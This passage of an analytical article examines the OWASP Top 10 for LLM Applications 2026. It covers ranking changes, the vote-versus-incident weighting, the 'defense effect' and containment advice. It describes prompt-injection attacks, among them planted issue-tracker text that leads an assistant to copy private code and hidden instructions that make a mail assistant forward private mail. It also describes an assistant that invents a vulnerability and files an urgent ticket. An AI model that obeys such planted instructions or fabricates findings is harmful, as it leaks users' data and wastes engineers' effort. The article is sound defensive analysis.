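| 10. Improper Output Handling | 5 | Down 5 | All five entries below it overtook it |

Unbounded Consumption rose four places and Excessive Agency three, although *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by the security vendor Invicti, calls Excessive Agency the biggest climb on the list. In an article with the same title, Mend.io attributes the rise of Unbounded Consumption to the vote and adds that companies can now see the cost on their invoices. Agents are a likely reason for that cost. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one user request can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, and that a failed step may repeat many times. Companies can therefore no longer cap their costs by limiting the number of requests.

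Six entries in the 2026 list are in the same order relative to one another as in 2025: Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure, Supply Chain, Data and Model Poisoning, Hidden Context Exposure, and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. Three other entries rose past some of them and one fell. In its own *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, HackerDNA, a training site for security testers, counts eight entries that changed position, which makes the reshuffle sound larger than it was. Six items can be arranged in 720 different orders, so the match between the two years is unlikely to be chance. Practitioners' opinions may have been stable, or many voters may have started from the old list.

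Excessive Agency rose even though OWASP changed its text relatively little. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, interprets this to mean that a danger already described has now appeared in practice. OWASP expanded the Prompt Injection entry much more, adding a good deal of material on agents. In one example, an attacker with few privileges plants text in an issue tracker that the victim's assistant trusts. The assistant then uses the victim's credentials to copy private code or a database that the attacker could not have accessed directly.

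Accounts differ on why Improper Output Handling fell so far. According to HackerDNA, OWASP moved it because developers understand it well and can fix it with methods they already use on websites. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that it dropped because everything above it became more urgent, and called this "a relative move on a crowded list". Although the entry fell, OWASP widened it to cover output that a programmer's terminal interprets as control codes, and programs that automatically load images named in a model's answer. The 2023 list described an example of the second problem under Prompt Injection, in which an image address leaked a user's conversation.

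### Why the ranks cannot be simple averages

The announcement and the press accounts give the weights but not the formula. The most obvious formula would multiply an entry's rank in the vote by 0.75 and its rank in the incident data by 0.25, add the two, and order the entries from lowest total to highest.

The published descriptions give some of these places only roughly. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not make the top ten on raw incidents alone, so it ranks eleventh at best in the data. Invicti says the vote and the data fully agree on Sensitive Information Disclosure, which suggests second place in both. The places below for Excessive Agency and Misinformation are plausible guesses.

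| Entry | Vote | Incidents | Weighted average | Published rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Excessive Agency | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 11 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 2 | 7.25 | 7 |

On these figures, prompt injection would have dropped to third. It could stay first only if Sensitive Information Disclosure averaged more than 3.5, for example by placing fourth in both measures. The voters' second and third choices would then have to rank very low in the incident data to end up behind it. That is possible, but it would mean more large disagreements than the two Invicti describes.

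OWASP may instead have combined scores, which show how far apart entries are. Suppose each measure runs from 0 to 100, and prompt injection gets 95 from voters and 4 from the incident data, while Sensitive Information Disclosure gets 70 and 75. The totals are 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 4 = 72.25 and 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 75 = 71.25, so prompt injection stays first. With these weights, it stays first whenever its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in the data. A fairly large lead among voters would explain the published order without any special treatment of prompt injection.

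The editors may instead have looked at the combined result and made an exception for prompt injection. Invicti gives this some support by calling OWASP's explanation for the low incident count the main reason that prompt injection keeps first place. But ReversingLabs reports that the weighting of three quarters to one quarter determines every final rank. If so, the explanation had no effect on the ranking. The vote scores and the number of incidents per entry would show which account is right.

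If prompt injection ranks eleventh or lower by incident count, at least ten categories have more incidents. The published list has only nine other entries, so OWASP must have considered at least one category that had more incidents than prompt injection but did not make the list.

### The defense effect and its rivals

OWASP attributes the small number of recorded injections to a "defense effect". It says teams work hard to stop the attack, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine. Patel and Invicti both treat the low count as a sign that the defenses work.

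Defenses must explain some of the shortage of successful attacks on record. After Zapier added its confirmation button, for example, the next attempt to delete a user's mail through ChatGPT may have failed and gone unrecorded. But according to HackerDNA, OWASP also tells readers that there is no reliable way to prevent injection, and Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. Unreliable defenses can still stop crude attacks, or limit the damage so that a hijacked assistant does nothing worth reporting. If attackers are gaining ground, though, we would expect more successful attacks on record unless something other than defenses keeps them out.

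Victims may not notice an injection or may not report it. The classifiers may also have labeled the outcome of an attack instead of its cause. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant forward private mail, the incident may be recorded only as a leak, and a classifier would reasonably choose Sensitive Information Disclosure.

The GitHub study by Shifat and colleagues suggests that labeling matters. Prompt Injection had the third-highest count in that study, but seven of its 18 advisories also carried the labels Improper Output Handling and Excessive Agency. If the researchers had allowed only one label and always chosen the last step of the attack, its count would have fallen from 18 to at most 11. This comparison is not conclusive, because OWASP's corpus includes harms as well as flaws in software packages. Still, defenses alone do not easily explain a drop from third place to below tenth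 when both collections draw on records of vulnerabilities.

Attackers may also simply try it less often than practitioners fear. Each explanation leads to different expectations, so evidence could separate them.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Defenses stop most attacks | Many attempts, with more successes where defenses are weak | Compare logs of attempts and successes from well and poorly defended applications |
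| Victims miss or hide attacks | Many more cases in private files than in public databases | Give researchers confidential access to companies' investigations |
| Classifiers label the outcome | Many recorded leaks and harmful actions that began with an injection | Have people relabel a random sample, with separate fields for cause and outcome |
| Attackers seldom try | Few attempts even against easy targets | Set up decoy assistants with weak defenses and tempting data |

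More than one explanation could be true. The relabeling would be the easiest test to run, because OWASP already has the records and could learn a lot from a few hundred of them.

A new law may help with under-reporting. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours when attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product, Constantin reports. They must send a fuller notice within 72 hours, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover. However, the law covers products, not how a company deploys an agent. If a business connects a sound mail assistant to far too many tools, a resulting injection could go unreported.

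Without such evidence, the defense effect makes it impossible for incident data to count against prompt injection's first place. A rise in recorded injections would show that the danger is growing, and a fall would show that teams are holding it off. OWASP also needs to apply the idea consistently. Web developers have had good defenses against Improper Output Handling for decades, and if HackerDNA is right, that was a reason to move the entry down. Output handling does have dependable fixes, which prompt injection lacks, but if strong defenses are a reason to distrust a low incident count, the editors should consider them for every entry.

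The vote and the incident data may measure different things. A practitioner may rank prompt injection by how much damage it would do if teams relaxed their defenses, while incidents show the damage that occurs despite those defenses. A country that vaccinates nearly everyone against tetanus has good reason to continue, but its health ministry would not list tetanus as a leading cause of death, because few people get it. OWASP's readers need to know whether first place means "keep spending on this" or "this is causing the most harm now". The incident data bear only on the second meaning, and they suggest that prompt injection is not causing the most harm now.

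### Why misinformation ranked so differently

The vote and the data disagreed most on misinformation, this time in the opposite direction. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom of the list, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. OWASP argues that the consequences of false output have changed. In its words, quoted by Invicti, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action", because a model's answer may now trigger a tool, generate code or guide another agent.

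Invicti gives the example of an assistant that checks a codebase and files reports on anything that looks broken. It invents a serious vulnerability and files an urgent ticket, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw. If the assistant could also change the code, it might try to fix something that already worked. No attacker is involved, and stricter permissions would prevent only the unnecessary code change, since filing tickets is the assistant's job.

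Mend.io concludes that practitioners think mostly about attackers, while the most expensive failures involve no attacker. That focus may well explain the gap between the expert vote and the incident data, but the data can't show which failures are most expensive. OWASP counted incidents, so a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours counts as much as one giving a harmful medical answer.

Voters could also have known that false answers are common and still ranked them low because they agreed with Rich Harang that misinformation is not strictly a security issue. OWASP could check this by asking voters both how often each problem occurs and how much a security team should worry about it. If voters estimated the frequencies correctly, the disagreement would be about the list's scope, and more incident data would not resolve it.

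The labels may be a problem here as well. Huwyler's largest group of incidents, misuse, includes deepfakes and disinformation. No OWASP entry covers fraud committed with a cloned voice, but a classifier that had to choose one might pick Misinformation because the name sounds closest. That entry covers false output that a person or program relies on by mistake. It is a guess that the classifiers made this error, but reading a sample of the records they put in that category would quickly show whether they did.

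### A diagram of entry points, amplifiers and impacts

OWASP's document includes a diagram that more directly addresses the old complaint that the list mixes different kinds of things. Eric describes it as a set of rings, with entry points on the outside, amplifiers in the middle, and three impacts at the center. An attacker moves inward from any entry point, while a defender starts with the impacts that would hurt the company most and works outward.

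The amplifiers are Excessive Agency, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Improper Output Handling. They usually make an attack worse rather than start it, for example by turning a wrong answer into a leak or a harmful action. If each of the other six entries belongs to one ring, Prompt Injection, Supply Chain, and Data and Model Poisoning are probably entry points, and Sensitive Information Disclosure, Unbounded Consumption, and Misinformation are probably impacts.

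The theft of bank mail through a hidden instruction fits this arrangement well. The attacker enters through prompt injection, excessive agency lets the assistant send the messages, and the impact is disclosure. In 2023 these were competing headings, so classifying the theft meant choosing one, but the diagram includes all three as parts of the same event.

Some cases still do not fit the rings neatly. OWASP draws all four amplifiers with dashed outlines because each belongs to more than one ring. Excessive Agency, for example, can be an entry point when the problem starts with a malicious tool that the agent called earlier. OWASP also notes that some supply chain attacks cause an impact without moving through the rings. Misinformation is even harder to place, because an invented vulnerability harms a company without anyone entering from outside. The diagram therefore has no place for the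 origin of this harm, only for its effect.

The middle ring also groups entries by their role in an attack rather than by what they are. Improper Output Handling is a weakness in code, Excessive Agency is a design practice, and Hidden Context Exposure is a kind of disclosure. A developer can't tell from the word "amplifier" whether to change code, remove permissions or move a secret. The diagram therefore resolves the objection that the list mixes different kinds of entry if the reader wants to follow an attack, but not if the reader wants to repair the flaw.

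It also doesn't affect the numbering. OWASP still ranks an entry point first, an impact second and an amplifier third, although one attack can involve all three. If OWASP recorded each incident with a separate field for each ring, it could publish separate rankings of the most common entry points and impacts.

Such records would also help test the defense effect. If classifiers tend to label outcomes, incident counts should be high for impacts and low for entry points. The large gaps follow this pattern, since prompt injection is an entry point with few incidents and misinformation is an impact with many. Two entries are weak evidence, but labeling explains them at least as well as the defense effect does.

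Eric had already divided the ten entries by where a company would defend against them. Six concern the path of a single request. Two, Supply Chain and Data and Model Poisoning, concern models and data that persist between requests. The other two, Unbounded Consumption and Misinformation, concern resources and trust. Before reading the list, he had predicted that about seven entries would call mainly for limited permissions, authorization outside the model, and checks on output. He found six, or six and a half if poisoning is read generously. Dividing the entries by where to defend is probably more useful for assigning work, because the people who approve a new model are often not the ones who set an assistant's permissions.

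### From System Prompt Leakage to Hidden Context Exposure

The renamed entry covers the system prompt as well as tool descriptions, retrieved internal policies, and other instructions that an application may give a model without showing the user. OWASP now treats these as hidden context and tells developers to assume that outsiders can discover it. SC Media reports that OWASP advises against storing passwords or access tokens in hidden context, or relying on it alone to decide what a user may do.

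*The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, an article by Meiri (2026) for the security company Akamai, gives a reason to include tool descriptions. Attackers increasingly explore a system's logic, tools and limits before they attack. If a mail assistant reveals that it has a "forward" tool and which values the tool expects, an attacker can write a much more precise hidden instruction. The description itself is not worth stealing, which is presumably why OWASP treats the entry as an amplifier.

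Meiri also writes that Hidden Context Exposure has risen in prominence, but it fell from seventh place to eighth. Both it and Improper Output Handling grew in scope while dropping in rank, which makes the two editions' ranks hard to compare. An analyst who has counted leaked system prompts since 2025 would have to go back and look for leaked tool descriptions before comparing the totals.

The renamed entry overlaps with Sensitive Information Disclosure. Eric explains that Sensitive Information Disclosure covers the information that leaks, while the renamed entry covers a common place it leaks from, so a password in a system prompt falls under both. According to Invicti, the severity of an exposure ranges from informational to critical, where it can help an attacker run code or steal large amounts of data. That range is sensible, but a manager can learn almost nothing from the heading alone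 about how quickly to act.

### Containing a model that attackers can fool

The project's leaders open the edition by telling readers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and instead to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. This is a clear improvement on the 2025 advice about prompt injection, which first recommended putting instructions in the system prompt. HackerDNA reports that OWASP now also recommends checking for Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and outside communication before deployment.

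Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login management software, told ReversingLabs that this is practical because ordinary software can enforce the same permission every time, whereas nobody can guarantee what a model will do with a hostile document. If the agent's credential opens only one customer record instead of the whole database, a successful injection exposes only that record.

Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, accepts the principle of this approach but expects companies to respond with more approval steps, which cannot cover behavior that an agent generates anew each time it runs. An agent also needs some freedom to find and repair its own faults, so Maccherone would instead invest in detecting failures quickly and learning from them. This is a fair warning about agents that maintain software, where a bad change is often easy to reverse. It is much weaker for the mail assistant,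 because feedback cannot bring back a message that a stranger has already read.

On who should build the surrounding system, Mend.io argues that neither the model that produced the output nor its vendor should check the result, because the writer and the checker would share blind spots. The argument is sound, though Mend.io sells independent checks and so benefits from the conclusion. Wilson also has a commercial interest, as chief AI and product officer at the security company Exabeam, and Constantin advises keeping that in mind when reading Wilson's case for controls outside the model.

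ReversingLabs reports that the leaders also say they can support this advice with evidence for the first time. The incidents support part of it, since Excessive Agency ranks high in both the vote and the data, so unnecessary permissions apparently contribute to real damage. But incident records mostly leave out failed attacks, so they can't show how much containment helps. Measuring that would require running the same attacks against the same assistant, once with broad permissions and once with narrow ones, and comparing the losses.
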